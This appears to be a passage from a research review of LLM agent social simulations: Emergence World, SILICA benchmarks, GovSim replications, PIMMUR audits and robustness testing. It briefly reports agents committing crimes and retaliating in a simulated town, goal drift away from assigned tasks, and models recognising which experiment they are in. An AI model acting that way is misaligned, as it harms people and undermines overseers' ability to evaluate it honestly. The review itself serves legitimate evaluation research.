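Emergence AI compares ordinary agent tests to exams, with one task, a clean environment and a score within hours. Companies will run agents for weeks, next to agents from other suppliers that they don't control. Over that time, small biases can compound through an agent's own memory and the reactions of others. Emergence AI therefore wants safety tests to cover the whole population and its environment as well as each model. It also thinks agent societies tend to tip suddenly into order or collapse instead of declining slowly, which would leave little time to intervene.

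People outside the company also make part of this case. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* cites recent work on "open-world evaluations", whose proponents want to study groups of agents in long, qualitatively rich settings because groups face pressures that single agents do not.

One of the study's own findings weakens the argument for long runs. Akkil and colleagues observe that the towns had diverged within the first week and that their final character was more or less fixed by then. They see this as a hopeful sign that early data might predict later trouble. But if they are right, a one-week run would have distinguished the towns almost as well as a 15-day run, and two of the towns were already dead. The second week added particular events, such as Kade's retaliation and the levelling-off of crime in the mixed town, which they suggest may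 reflect growing restraint. The company's post adds the less flattering fact that seven of the ten agents had died. One of the dead was probably Mira, a Gemini agent that voted for its own removal. Mira and Flora had committed 91% of the violations on the researchers' list.

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* includes the opinions of two outside researchers. Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University agreed that short tests reveal too little about drift and instability, but said that open-ended environments make it harder to isolate causes and compare runs. She would use short and long tests together, and regards the town as a way to explore what could happen, not to forecast what agents will do.

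Adrian Kosowski, chief scientist of the AI company Pathway, warned against "overinterpreting single runs". In his view, long tests become science only when researchers can reproduce, disturb and explain the sudden changes they observe. He also doubted that open-ended environments show autonomy, because specific guidance often directs the agents in them. The roles in Emergence World are a fair example of such guidance. He considers the greatest danger to be goal drift, in which an agent's working objective moves away from what a person asked of it. Emergence World is poorly suited to measuring this because its agents have roles and ambitions but no employer who depends on their work. Agents on a shared server pool would have such an employer, and researchers could measure how far they deviated from the assigned task.

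A platform that stores its complete state could meet Kosowski's conditions. As Qubit describes it, the second experiment had no unattacked town for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the later disorder the attacks caused. A researcher could make twenty copies of a town on the ninth day, continue running them all, and send the false memorandum to half. A third group of copies could receive a true notice that the town will close on a certain date, while the agents still have credits to lend and debts to repay.

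## Comparisons with human behaviour

No group of people has lived in Emergence World, so it is unknown whether human residents would have committed more or fewer crimes than Gemini's agents. Human data do exist for cooperation games, which economists and psychologists have run in laboratories for decades.

### Believability and behavioural fidelity

Smallville's agents were believable, but believability does not guarantee behavioural fidelity, the match with measured human behaviour. An agent that puts ten tokens into a common pot and gives a sensible reason is believable, even if most people in its place would put in three. Behaviour that matches people's can also seem implausible. In the human experiment behind *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, some participants may have chosen at random, and a rater would probably judge an agent that did the same as less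 believable. Believability is also easier for a language model to achieve, because the model has learned from human writing what readers find plausible.

Fidelity to human behaviour has several levels. People and agents could both contribute an average of 10 of their 20 tokens over a public-goods game and still differ in all the ways below.

| Level | How two groups with the same average can differ |
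|---|---|
| Distribution | In one, everybody gives 10. In the other, half give 20 and half give nothing. |
| Change over time | Contributions fall from 15 to 5, or rise from 5 to 15. |
| Response to an institution | When the researcher allows fines, one group goes up to 18 and the other down to 6. |
| Individual rule of conduct | Members match what the others gave last round, or ignore it. |

The level that matters depends on the claim. A researcher predicting the effect of a fine needs agents that respond to fines as people do, and would trust the prediction more if the individual rules matched too.

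### SILICA

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) built SILICA, a set of five environments with published human results, and tested twelve open-weight models (models anyone can download) in it. The study consisted of 9,115 runs, all on one consumer graphics card.

The environments are a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a ten-round public-goods game with the same numbers as the example at the start of this report, a set of bargaining games, a guessing game and a naming game. In the guessing game, two players each request between 11 and 20 points and receive that amount, plus a bonus of 20 if they request exactly one point less than the other player. In the naming game, 24 agents meet in random pairs and try to say the same name.

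| What people do | Models that match |
|---|---|
| Cooperate in 20% to 50% of prisoner's dilemma rounds | 0 of 12 |
| Contribute about half their tokens in round 1 of the public-goods game | 8 of 11 |
| Contribute about 15% in round 10 | 0 of 11 |
| Offer 40% of the sum in the ultimatum game | 1 of 12 |
| Give away 28% in the dictator game, where the other player has no say | 0 of 12 |
| Always settle on a shared name | 10 of 12 |
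| Abandon that name once a committed minority reaches 21% to 25% | 0 of 7 |

In a small, noisy study, an ordinary significance test may find no difference between a model and people even when one exists. For the contributions and offers, Bin Tareaf used equivalence tests instead. A model passes only if the 90% confidence interval for its difference from the human value lies wholly inside a margin fixed in advance, which was ±0.10 of the tokens for public goods and ±0.05 of the sum for ultimatum offers. Mistral 7B, for example, contributed 0.54 of its tokens in the first round, against 0.50 for people. Over 30 runs, the interval for this difference is about 0.015 to 0.065, so the model passes.

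The eight first-round matches are weaker evidence of human-like behaviour than they appear, because half is also the obvious round number to give. Qwen3-14B gave half in both the first and last rounds, with almost no variation between runs. A program that always answered "half" would also match human behaviour in the first round and fail to match it in the last.

People then contribute less and less, but seven of the eleven models ended the game contributing more than at the start, and three did not change. Only Qwen3-32B declined, from 15%, the level where people finish, to nothing. Much older and simpler programs matched people better. Contributions by a hand-written agent that gives roughly what others gave fell from 48% to 7%, close to the human path. A simple learning rule from 1995 cooperated in 42% of prisoner's dilemma rounds, which is within the human range, while every language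 model fell outside it.

#### Punishment

Among people, the option to punish free riders raises contributions. In SILICA it significantly lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models for which the comparison was possible, by up to 53% of the tokens. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment and did not change in the two that never punished. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents understand punishment but react to it in the opposite way to people. The agents could also have punished more because contributions were already falling.

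This result is also hard to interpret because the models contributed nearly the maximum even without punishment. Gemma 2 ended at 99% and Llama 3.1 at 97%, so no institution could have raised their contributions much. Human groups end near 15% without punishment, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. A simulation that doesn't reproduce those low contributions can't fairly test whether punishment raises them, though this explains only why contributions failed to rise, not why they fell. Teo's Qwen 2.5 models and the agents in SanctSim also used punishment differently from people, so the mismatch does not depend on one set of prompts.

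#### The order of two actions

SILICA also repeats each game with one detail altered. Changes to content, such as giving the agents a selfish persona or telling them to reason step by step, altered behaviour significantly in 56 of 111 comparisons. Presenting the same information in another form did so in only 8 of 71. This is reassuring on the whole, since agents should respond to content.

The eight exceptions were large, however. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and 40 points in Llama 3.1. Presenting the persona as a table instead of a sentence stopped Phi-3 from ever forming a convention, which it had done in 90% of runs. Qwen3-14B normally cooperated in 85% of rounds, so reversing the order of the actions would leave it at about 27%, inside the human range. A researcher who happened to use that order could have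 reported that the model cooperates like people. The finding matters just as much for testing AI agents, because a company's software also has to list an agent's options in some order.

#### Memory or calculation

To test whether agents recall published behaviour or calculate their payoffs, Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game so that the published behaviour does not earn the most points. In the ordinary game, a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third of the sum. In the altered version, a responder who rejects gets 40 of the 100 points. An agent that calculates will reject any offer below 40, while one that repeats the published behaviour will reject only offers below about 33.

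The two accounts therefore disagree only about offers in the 30s. In the original design one model played both sides, and seven of nine models never made themselves such an offer. Bin Tareaf therefore confronted every responder with a fixed list of offers from 10 to 50 points, and the models behaved in very different ways:

- R1-Distill, a small model trained to reason at length, refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above, as the payoffs require.
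- Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which puts its limit where people's is in the ordinary game.
- Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including 10 points when refusing would have brought it 40.
- Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5 refused nearly everything even in the ordinary game, where accepting always pays.

Of the twelve agents, only R1-Distill set its rejection limit in the right place. Average rejection rates alone would have been misleading for several of the others, because an agent that refuses everything looks as if it is following the new payoffs.

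A similar sign of memory appeared in a prisoner's dilemma that Bin Tareaf altered so that cooperating earns more in every round, whatever the other player does. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Textbooks predict last-round defection in the ordinary game, but here it only lowered the agent's score. Asking a model whether it knows the experiment cannot replace such tests, because the models' ability to name the game did not predict how they played it.

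The naming game bears on the dispute over whether agents form conventions or recall them. In five of the models, the first twenty pairs all agreed immediately, always on the first name in the list. By chance, only one pair in ten would match. Bin Tareaf first took this as evidence of recall, but every agent had seen the ten names in the same order. When each agent got its own shuffled list, the five models still converged on a single name, but took 75 to 129 interactions. The earlier runs had reached a convention by the fiftieth interaction, the earliest point at which the measure could detect one. So the agents do negotiate, starting from a shared preference for certain names. Barrie and Törnberg were right that agreement alone proves little, but Flint Ashery and colleagues were also right that interaction between the agents plays a part. The agents still converge at least twice as fast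 as a standard hand-written naming model, which needs about 2,000 interactions.

#### How much weight SILICA can bear

SILICA is a single-author preprint, and no independent analyst has checked the code. Bin Tareaf publicly deposited the margins and main outcomes about three hours before the first run, which protects against choosing them to suit the results, although the deposit was not a formal registration. The scheme for grading claims as exploratory, robust or transferable came later. Only the formation of conventions was graded robust, and nothing was graded transferable.

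The largest model had 32 billion parameters and none was a frontier model, so the results are weak evidence about the systems that companies deploy in autumn 2026. The one reasoning model completed only part of the programme. The human reference values are also limited, because they are mostly averages from studies of university students in Western countries, and three rest on a single experiment each. Offers in the ultimatum game vary a good deal between cultures, so a model whose offers differ from the reference value might still behave like people in some places.

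### Cooperation on a network

SILICA compares models with published summaries, whereas *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* uses the human choices themselves, from the experiment on networks mentioned earlier. People and agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, either on a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each or on an uneven network of 604 players with between 2 and 16. For each neighbour who cooperated, a player earned 7 units by cooperating or 10 by defecting. Players earned nothing from neighbours who defected. The prompt labelled the two moves GREEN and BROWN to make the game harder to recognise. It also falsely described the agents' neighbours as human, which substantially changed the agents' behaviour.

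The table compares how often individuals cooperated over the whole game. The spread is the standard deviation between individuals, in percentage points. In two conditions the neighbours changed every round.

| Network | People: average | People: spread | Agents: average | Agents: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Uneven network | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
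| Lattice, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

The averages are within ten points of one another, and the curves over time have similar shapes, as already described. The agents varied much less than people did, except on the uneven network with fixed neighbours, and even there the researchers found a poor match. On that network, a baseline in which every player cooperates at random, with a probability equal to the human average, came closer to the distribution of human cooperation rates than the language model did.

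Individual decision rules also differed. People in the experiment were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had done so, and this roughly linear relationship depended on their own last move. The agents responded more steeply, and on the lattice those that had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated. Persuading a few players to cooperate could therefore spread cooperation among people but reduce it among these agents, even though cooperation follows nearly the same curve in both populations without an intervention.

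The researchers also replaced some agents with players that choose at random. They used 20% as an illustration, but on the lattice the average curve fitted best at 60%, with half the error of the language model alone (0.049 against 0.098). Random players cooperate half the time, so they raise an average that was too low. If adding random players improves the fit this much, a good fit to the average curve is weak evidence about how people decide.

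#### Choosing the best-fitting model

All these figures come from one model, Llama 4. The researchers first ran nine open-weight models on the lattice, found that their cooperation levels differed widely, and kept the one closest to the human data for the main analysis. They disclose this and describe the choice of model as a substantive assumption, but it means that the agreement with the human data partly reflects how the model was selected.

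Suppose the nine models' average cooperation had nothing to do with human behaviour and could fall anywhere between 0% and 100% with equal probability. Each model would have a 16% chance of landing within 8 points of the human 37%, and the chance that at least one of the nine did so would be 1 − 0.84⁹, or about 79%. Llama 4's average on the lattice was 7.7 points from the human figure, so it is weak evidence that language models cooperate as much as people do. It supports only the claim that a researcher who has the human data can find a model with a similar average. The shape of the curve and the results on the uneven network are somewhat better evidence, since the researchers did not use them to choose the model, but they come from the same experiment and the same game.

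Choosing the model that best matched people makes the negative findings more convincing, however, because even that model showed too little variety and followed the wrong rules. The second-best model, Qwen3-32B, also produced too narrow a range of individuals. Researchers could test whether the aggregate match holds beyond this game by picking a model on this experiment and then comparing it, without further adjustment, with people playing a different dilemma.

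### Agents built from interviews

One remedy for agents that vary too little is to base each one on a real person's history. Joon Sung Park, who led the work on Smallville, and colleagues did this with 1,052 people, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*. An AI interviewer talked with each participant, and the researchers built an agent from the interview. Participants and agents then answered the same questions, and each agent was judged against its participant's answers. The tests included a general survey of attitudes, a personality questionnaire and five economic games, which Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* lists as the dictator game, both sides of a trust game, a public-goods game and the prisoner's dilemma.

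The current version of the study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), reports that agents given both interview and survey material reached 72.8% accuracy. Training a model on this material and the outcomes to be predicted raised accuracy to 75.2%, while training with demographic facts alone gave 62.2%. The interview and survey material also removed a median of 53.5% of the distortions that earlier critics described.

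Interviews and surveys did not improve the agents' predictions in the economic games. Agents that knew only a person's demographics had an average error of 0.27, and agents with interviews and surveys had 0.29. When the same people played again, their second choices differed from their first by 0.21, which is about the lowest error any prediction could achieve. The agents also remained too rational, and the extra material did not reliably make their choices more like people's.

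This is the weakest result in the study and the most relevant one for cooperation. An interview records what people say about their lives and opinions, which helps to predict their survey answers. It may be less useful for predicting whether they will share money with a stranger, because people do not always know or admit how they would act. A simulated village built from villagers' interviews could get their views on fishing quotas right and still be wrong about who keeps to them.

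### Posts and replies on X

Social media posts record human behaviour outside the laboratory. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, tried to reproduce politicians' posts on X and individual users' replies, in English and German, using messages from the first half of 2023. They gave a small Llama model examples of a user's earlier messages in its prompt and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on such messages.

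With prompting alone, the generated English replies shared almost no wording with the real ones, scoring 0.019 on BLEU, which measures overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. Further training raised the score to 0.239 in English, but only from 0.005 to 0.021 in German. A separate program predicted whether a user would reply to a post, and was right in about 98% of English cases and 70% of German ones. BLEU gives low scores to replies that make the same point in different words, but other measures showed a similar gap between the languages.

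Münker and colleagues conclude that researchers should run simulations only in the setting where the simulations were fitted and checked. They also equate "empirical realism" with "ecological validity" and hold that only replication of real individuals can prove it. In this report, such replication is called behavioural fidelity and is one part of ecological validity. Their agents wrote one message at a time and modelled only the most active users, so even a perfect score would not have shown how an argument among them develops over a week.

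### What partial fidelity is good for

Supporters of simulation can accept most of these findings. The position paper *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis et al., 2025) lists "alienness" as a problem, meaning that models can reach accurate results through mechanisms unlike human ones. This describes the network experiment well. The paper responds that most studies have used only a small fraction of the available ways to improve accuracy. One of its suggestions is to ask the model to predict, as an expert would, what a person would do, instead of playing that person.

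A simulation can suggest a good experiment without being right about everything. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins start with a simple agent in Concordia, running on GPT-4o, and add components only when it fails to reproduce a known human result. They first tried to reproduce a study in which people paid to punish somebody who had been selfish to a third person, and others then trusted the punishers more. The simplest agents always punished. Agents with varied personas differed in their behaviour, as people do, and agents with a component for reasoning about the other player's intentions sent punishers 22% more money.

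The second target was a public-goods experiment with gossip and votes to exclude a member. The agents from the first study reproduced three of its six effects. They did not reproduce the decline in contributions in the plain game, a failure Bin Tareaf also found in most models. After Cross and colleagues added a component that prompts agents to maximise their long-term earnings, five of the six effects appeared. They dropped an alternative component that asked agents about their emotions because it made contributions higher with gossip alone than with gossip and exclusion, the reverse of the human result.

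They then used the finished agents to predict results that the two original studies had not looked for. When punishment was secret, the share of agents that punished fell from 64.8% to 48.9%, and a discussion before each round of the public-goods game raised contributions by about 7%. Both predictions are specific enough to test by experiment, and if one is wrong, the only loss is the resources spent on the test.

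The method has the same weakness as choosing the best of nine models, since a researcher who keeps adding components will eventually find a set that fits. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-written prompts leave them this freedom. Telling agents to maximise earnings is also a fairly direct way to make them contribute less. The predictions are new only in the sizes of the effects, because the direction of both was already in the literature. Cross and colleagues note that earlier studies had found people more generous when watched, and that Ostrom had described communities agreeing on norms by talking. Both findings may therefore have been in GPT-4o's training data.

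SILICA suggests a narrower use. Bin Tareaf thinks researchers can defensibly use such agents to form hypotheses about how an interaction begins, but not to predict how it develops or what an institution will do. Cross and colleagues' two new predictions both concern institutions. They come from a larger model with more elaborate code around it, which might make them better, but the team had not tested either on people when they published, and they name that test as the most immediate next step.

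## Audits and repeat runs of published simulations

Cross and colleagues named the test that their predictions still needed, but two reviews suggest that many published simulations make claims about people with much weaker support. A few researchers have rerun published simulations to see whether the results hold.

### How researchers check their simulations

In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 papers in which interacting language-model agents stand in for people. They distinguished between external and internal evidence, which comes from outside or inside the simulation, and between subjective and objective evidence, which rests on judgement or measurement. Raters' judgements that an agent is believable are external and subjective. A comparison with logged posts from a real platform is external and objective.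 A sensitivity analysis, which varies the settings to see whether the result changes, is internal and objective.

Twenty-two of the 35 papers relied mainly on subjective evidence, and 15 of those offered no other kind. The judges were crowd workers, the researchers themselves or another language model. Some researchers defend using models as judges by pointing out that they do as well as people. Larooij and Törnberg reply that this is an argument against human judges, because people are poor at recognising machine-written text.

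Some papers that reported measurements did not measure the behavior they set out to study. Simulations of social media usually aim to show how a ranking algorithm affects users, but researchers often validate them by comparing the style of the generated posts with that of real ones. An algorithm's effect depends more on who reacts to whom, and when. Similarly, even if agents talked exactly like fishers, that would be little help to a researcher who wants to know how much fishers catch.

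Larooij and Törnberg conclude that most of the papers they reviewed relied on a single run and that none ran the sensitivity analysis needed to judge a simulation's reliability, although a few tried altered prompts. Their sample includes Smallville and Project Sid but not GovSim, which had five runs per scenario. Their search ended in March 2025, so the sample also excludes SILICA, a later study with 9,115 runs.

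### The PIMMUR audit

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, assessed 42 papers against six principles, whose initials form the name.

| Principle | What it requires | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in more than their names | GovSim's agents all get the same instructions |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | The prompt simply states that ten peers chose option A |
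| Memory | Earlier events shape later behaviour | Agents only rephrase the latest message |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not prescribe the behaviour under study | Agents must "demonstrate" confirmation bias |
| Unawareness | Models cannot tell what the experiment tests | All five models asked could tell what GovSim tests |
| Realism | Claims about people rest on human data | The only comparison is with a mathematical model |

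Zhou and colleagues report in their abstract that 90.7% of the studies violate at least one principle. They could code only 34 of the 42 papers because the frameworks of the other eight were inaccessible. Their table shows that three of the 34 satisfy all six principles, so 31, or 91.2%, violate at least one. No whole number of papers out of 34 gives 90.7%, but 39 out of 43 does, so the figure may come from an earlier count. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

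A more serious problem is that Smallville is one of the three. Its main evidence was raters' judgement that its agents were believable, which Larooij and Törnberg class as subjective. It could pass on realism because the coding rules let a study of a known social phenomenon qualify without new human data if it resembles what behavioural scientists have described. None of the six principles concerns the number of runs, so a simulation could satisfy them all with a single run.

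GovSim fails Zhou and colleagues' principles of profile and unawareness but passes on realism, even though Wu and colleagues list it as having no human baseline. Zhou and colleagues intend their principles for claims about human societies, so GovSim's identical agents are a fault only if they represent human villagers.

#### Recognising the experiment

To test unawareness, Zhou and colleagues showed the instructions from each paper to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen 3. A model succeeded if it named the social phenomenon under study and correctly described its mechanism. The models succeeded in 81 of 170 pairings of a model with a paper (47.6%). None identified the purpose of Smallville, where agents can do so many things that the prompt reveals little about what is being studied.

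This test measures what a model can work out when asked, which, as in SILICA, may not predict how it plays. Recognition could therefore have affected the result in 47.6% of cases, but the test does not measure how often it did.

The five models also classified 65.3% of the instructions as steering agents towards particular behaviour. The human coders found this fault in only about half of the papers, partly because the models often counted ordinary personality descriptions as steering.

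#### Five experiments run again

Zhou and colleagues then repeated five published experiments, first as designed and then with the faults removed.

| Experiment | What they changed | Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an order to show confirmation bias | 56.1% of agents believed it | 32.8% believed it |
| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Agents inferred relations from conversation instead of reading them | 60.7% of groups balanced | 34.4% balanced |
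| Telephone game | Removed an order to be accurate | Messages kept more of their meaning | Meaning decayed faster |
| Following the crowd | Agents talked with their peers instead of reading a tally of their answers | Agents switched to the peers' answer | They switched less, and in some settings not at all |
| Growth of a friendship network | Hid how many friends each agent had and let agents talk | Poor fit to the expected pattern (R² of 0.56) | Good fit (R² of 0.93), closer to Twitter data |

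Under the principles, the measured effects mostly weakened, although according to the abstract collective phenomena "often vanish or reverse." Belief in fake news and the share of balanced groups each fell by a little over 40%, and the friendship network came closer to human data.

The fake-news result is the clearest, because only one instruction changed and the gap persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts. The experiment on friends and enemies is harder to interpret. In the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory, a group is balanced if, for example, two friends share an enemy. Some agents in the original version cited the theory by name while deciding how to treat the others, which is good evidence that they recognised the experiment. But the revision that hid the theory also hid who was whose enemy, so the agents could not take sides accordingly.

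None of the five experiments is a social dilemma, and they used older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. They show how a prompt can produce a social result, but not how many published findings about cooperation would shrink in the same way.

A larger version of the audit seems to have followed. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on a Chinese business-news site, describes a September 2026 study of 576 simulations in 350 papers. The article doesn't name the study, but its method matches the audit's, including five repeated experiments whose effects often disappeared or reversed. Models identified the purpose in 65.2% of tests, and 50.6% of prompts contained restrictions that could influence or predetermine the outcome. The rise in recognition from 47.6% could reflect newer models or a different sample of papers.

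Researchers have also started to apply the principles to their own work. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which simulates AI providers and the media coverage they receive, reports that words such as "gaming" and "exploitability" do not appear in any agent's prompt. Leaving out such words is sensible, but a model may still infer the study's purpose from the situation. Asking several models to guess the purpose is a stronger check.

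### Running GovSim again

Four researchers at the University of Amsterdam repeated part of GovSim with about 70 hours of computing time. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* covers only the fishery scenario, with three runs per setting instead of the original five, and omits the Claude models and the largest open-weight ones.

In the repeat runs, every model tested again passed or failed as it had in 2024. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o preserved the lake for all twelve months in every run, while GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and the Llama models emptied it within two. GPT-4o's agents again gained about 71 tonnes each. The pasture and pollution scenarios, in which GPT-4o had survived only three of ten runs, have not been repeated, so the study confirms the original results only for the lake, the easiest scenario.

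The universalization sentence, which tells agents what happens if everyone takes more than a certain amount, again helped most weak models. It extended the survival of Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 by at least ten months but did nothing for Llama 2. GPT-4o agents preserved the lake without the sentence, but adding it raised their catch from 71 to 116 tonnes each. An appeal to consider others is unlikely to make agents fish more, but a sentence that contains the sustainable catch would, because it tells cautious agents how much they can safely take. This supports the suspicion that agents use the number more than the moral idea.

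The findings held up better than the software. The published set-up files did not work, and the GovSim team repaired them after the Amsterdam group got in touch. The group also found a bug in the GovSim team's released code for mixing different models.

#### New models and variants

Of the four models the study added, only DeepSeek-V3 preserved the lake without help, and its catch was nearly perfect. GPT-4o mini emptied the lake in the first month but lasted the full year when given the universalization sentence. The other two, both small Qwen 2.5 models, failed.

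In a new scenario, the agents share a house and decide how much rubbish each will carry out. Most models that had emptied the lake kept the house habitable, and GPT-4o mini and both Llama 3 models did so in every run. The researchers attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A simpler possible explanation is that these models tend to answer with a large number, such as "20", whatever the resource, which would ruin the group at the lake but help it in the house.

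Prompting the agents in Japanese hardly changed how long the lake lasted, and the researchers conclude that language made no significant difference. But DeepSeek-V3's catch fell from 119 to 86 tonnes per agent and GPT-4o's rose from 71 to 87, so language may have affected how well the agents used the lake.

Results for groups of mixed models depended heavily on their composition. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o mini agent always preserved the lake. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o mini agents, the lake survived in only one of three runs, and it never survived when GPT-4o mini agents were the majority. Among four GPT-4-turbo agents, one GPT-4o mini agent was enough to make every run fail.

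The repeat study also needs checking. According to its text, the larger Qwen model did worse with the universalization sentence, but its table shows that model's survival rising from 1 month to 7.7 months. The paper also gives the number of runs behind the table as three in one place and one in another.

### The same persona in three formats

Repeating an experiment with its original prompts can't show whether the result depends on those prompts. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore want researchers to test their simulations with perturbations, meaning deliberate changes to the prompt, format or setting, and check whether the results hold (*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*).

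Their main example is a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents' persona was always strategic and intent on maximising its payoff, but the researchers wrote it as plain prose, a bullet list or a table of keys and values. They ran each version 30 times. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the prose.

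Against a partner that always cooperates, agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the prose. Defecting against such a partner earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so this is the largest possible gap. In practically every round, the agents with the table must have defected and those with the prose must have cooperated. A researcher who had tried only one format would have concluded that GPT-5.2 reliably cooperates or reliably exploits its partner, depending on the format chosen.

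The effect of the format differed between models, with the largest gap in cooperation about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how the prompt presented the history of play had less effect, usually moving cooperation by less than 10 points. The effects of presentation were similarly uneven in SILICA, so researchers can't tell in advance which details are harmless.

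Ye and colleagues want the amount of testing to depend on the claim. A simulation that only suggests a hypothesis needs modest checks, one that claims to explain a mechanism needs more, and one that guides policy needs the most. They also separate changes to the wording or layout, which should not affect the results, from changes to the simulated situation, which may legitimately affect them. For example, if cooperation falls when agents can no longer talk, the researcher learns where her claim applies, but if it falls when she replaces a paragraph with bullet points, she learns that the claim depends on her implementation.

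Ye and colleagues accept the objection that all empirical methods are sensitive to researchers' choices, but reply that other fields have developed routines for dealing with this, such as repeating an analysis under every reasonable set of choices. The computation required is a greater obstacle. Testing three persona formats on four models with 30 runs each takes 360 runs for a single detail, which is feasible for a ten-round game but not for a town that runs for 15 days. Ye and colleagues propose that researchers test the details most likely to undermine their claim and report which ones they left untested. By their reasoning, however, open-ended simulations need the strongest audits, and these simulations are also the least practical to audit.

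### Counting runs

Much of the evidence about simulated societies is anecdotal, even when it comes with exact figures. The simplest case is a striking transcript, such as the one in the Amsterdam study where a GPT-4o mini agent that has overfished agrees to catch less. Only the counts of surviving runs show that such promises often come too late to save the lake.

Choosing one run to publish has a similar effect, as with Emergence World's "representative run" for each town, and a short calculation shows how little one run can rule out. If an outcome occurs in a share p of all runs, the chance of not seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of missing it is

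p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper limit at 95% confidence for an outcome that never appeared.

| Runs without the outcome | It may still occur in up to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% of runs |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

If a simulated town is run once and stays peaceful, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of runs that would turn violent is 95%. After ten peaceful runs with no violent ones, the limit is about a quarter, and for larger numbers of runs (n) it is approximately 3/n.

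The same formula applies to an outcome that appeared every time. GPT-4o preserved the lake in all five original runs, so its true survival rate could be as low as 55%. The three Amsterdam runs alone are consistent with a rate as low as 37%. If the model and code were the same, the eight runs together raise the lower limit to 69%. The repeat study strengthened the evidence, but eight runs are still far from enough to show that GPT-4o always preserves the lake.

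Researchers can also exaggerate their evidence by counting agents as if they were independent. Agents in one run read one another's messages and react to the same events, so ten agents that vote alike may provide little more evidence than one. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent observations as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of agents, m is the number in each run, and ρ is the correlation between agents in the same run. Ten runs with ten agents each give 100 agents. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 18 independent observations, and if ρ is 1, they are worth 10. A single run doesn't even allow a researcher to estimate ρ, because she has no other run to compare it with. Ye and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each run as one observation. Their 30 games between two agents contain 600 decisions, but they count as 30 data points.

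### What others need to repeat a study

The eight papers that Zhou and colleagues could not code are almost a fifth of their sample. To let others repeat a simulation, researchers need to release:

- every prompt exactly as the model received it, including personas, layout and the order of options
- the code, with the versions of the software it depends on and set-up files that somebody has tried on another computer
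- the exact model version, the dates of the runs, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are
- the number of runs they planned, and complete logs of all runs, including those that failed or that they left out of the analysis
- the code that computes the scores, and the judge's prompt if a language model does the scoring
- the perturbations they tried, with the results.

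The model is the hardest part of a simulation to preserve. Companies withdraw old versions of the models they host, and a general name such as "GPT-4o" can refer to different versions over time. Zhou and colleagues give dated versions, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, so readers at least know which ones they used. But once a provider withdraws a version, outsiders can only check the analysis against the logs and cannot run the experiment again. Researchers can reduce this risk by including at least one open-weight model and archiving a copy of it. If the result also appears in that model, others can still repeat part of the study years later.

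## Real stakes and agents observed outside the sandbox

Even a simulation that anyone can repeat exactly may differ from the shared server pool in its stakes. For a language-model agent, a stake can be any of these:

- a number in the prompt, such as the 5 points for defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, which has no effect on what the agent can do next
- a consequence inside the simulation that limits later action, as when an agent in Rehm's version of the lake starves and drops out, or an agent in Emergence World runs out of energy
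- an effect on real people, money or accounts, as when an agent deletes somebody's email or spends a community's funds.

A model responds only to the text it receives, so, apart from chance, it would behave the same way in a simulation and in a company's deployment if the text were the same. Real consequences can affect its behavior only by changing its later input, for example when an angry customer writes back. Real stakes still matter for ecological validity because real settings produce inputs that researchers didn't think to write, and because a model may respond differently to a prompt that looks like a test.

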